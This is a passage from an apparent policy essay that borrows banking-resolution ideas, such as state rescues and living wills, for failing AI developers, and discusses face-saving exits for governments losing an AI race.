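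A state rescue could follow the pattern of Banco Popular. The government would take over the failing developer, cancel its shares and keep the safety staff. Owners would have no reason to aim for this outcome, but they might still gamble to avoid it, so the government would need the power to act while the company could still pay its bills.

An AI developer could write a living will, as large American banks do, specifying who takes custody of its models, who pays to keep them secure, and which buyers the court must refuse. Ordinary bankruptcy is a poor substitute because it usually aims to get creditors the best price, and a leading developer's most valuable asset would be the model itself. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of Character.AI's users' chats, which were part of what the company had left to sell. A living will would cost little to prepare while the company is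 healthy, and it seems one of the easiest banking ideas to copy.

Softer exits matter most for states, since nobody can close or fine them. A losing government may accept terms if its rival offers a share of the benefits of AI and credibly promises not to use its lead for conquest. Making that promise credible is difficult because the winner could break it later. The terms also have to appeal to the person making the decision. An offer that is good for the country but sends its leader to prison may not stop the gamble. Offering that leader safe retirement might prevent a disaster, but it would also show other leaders that they can gamble recklessly and still retire safely.
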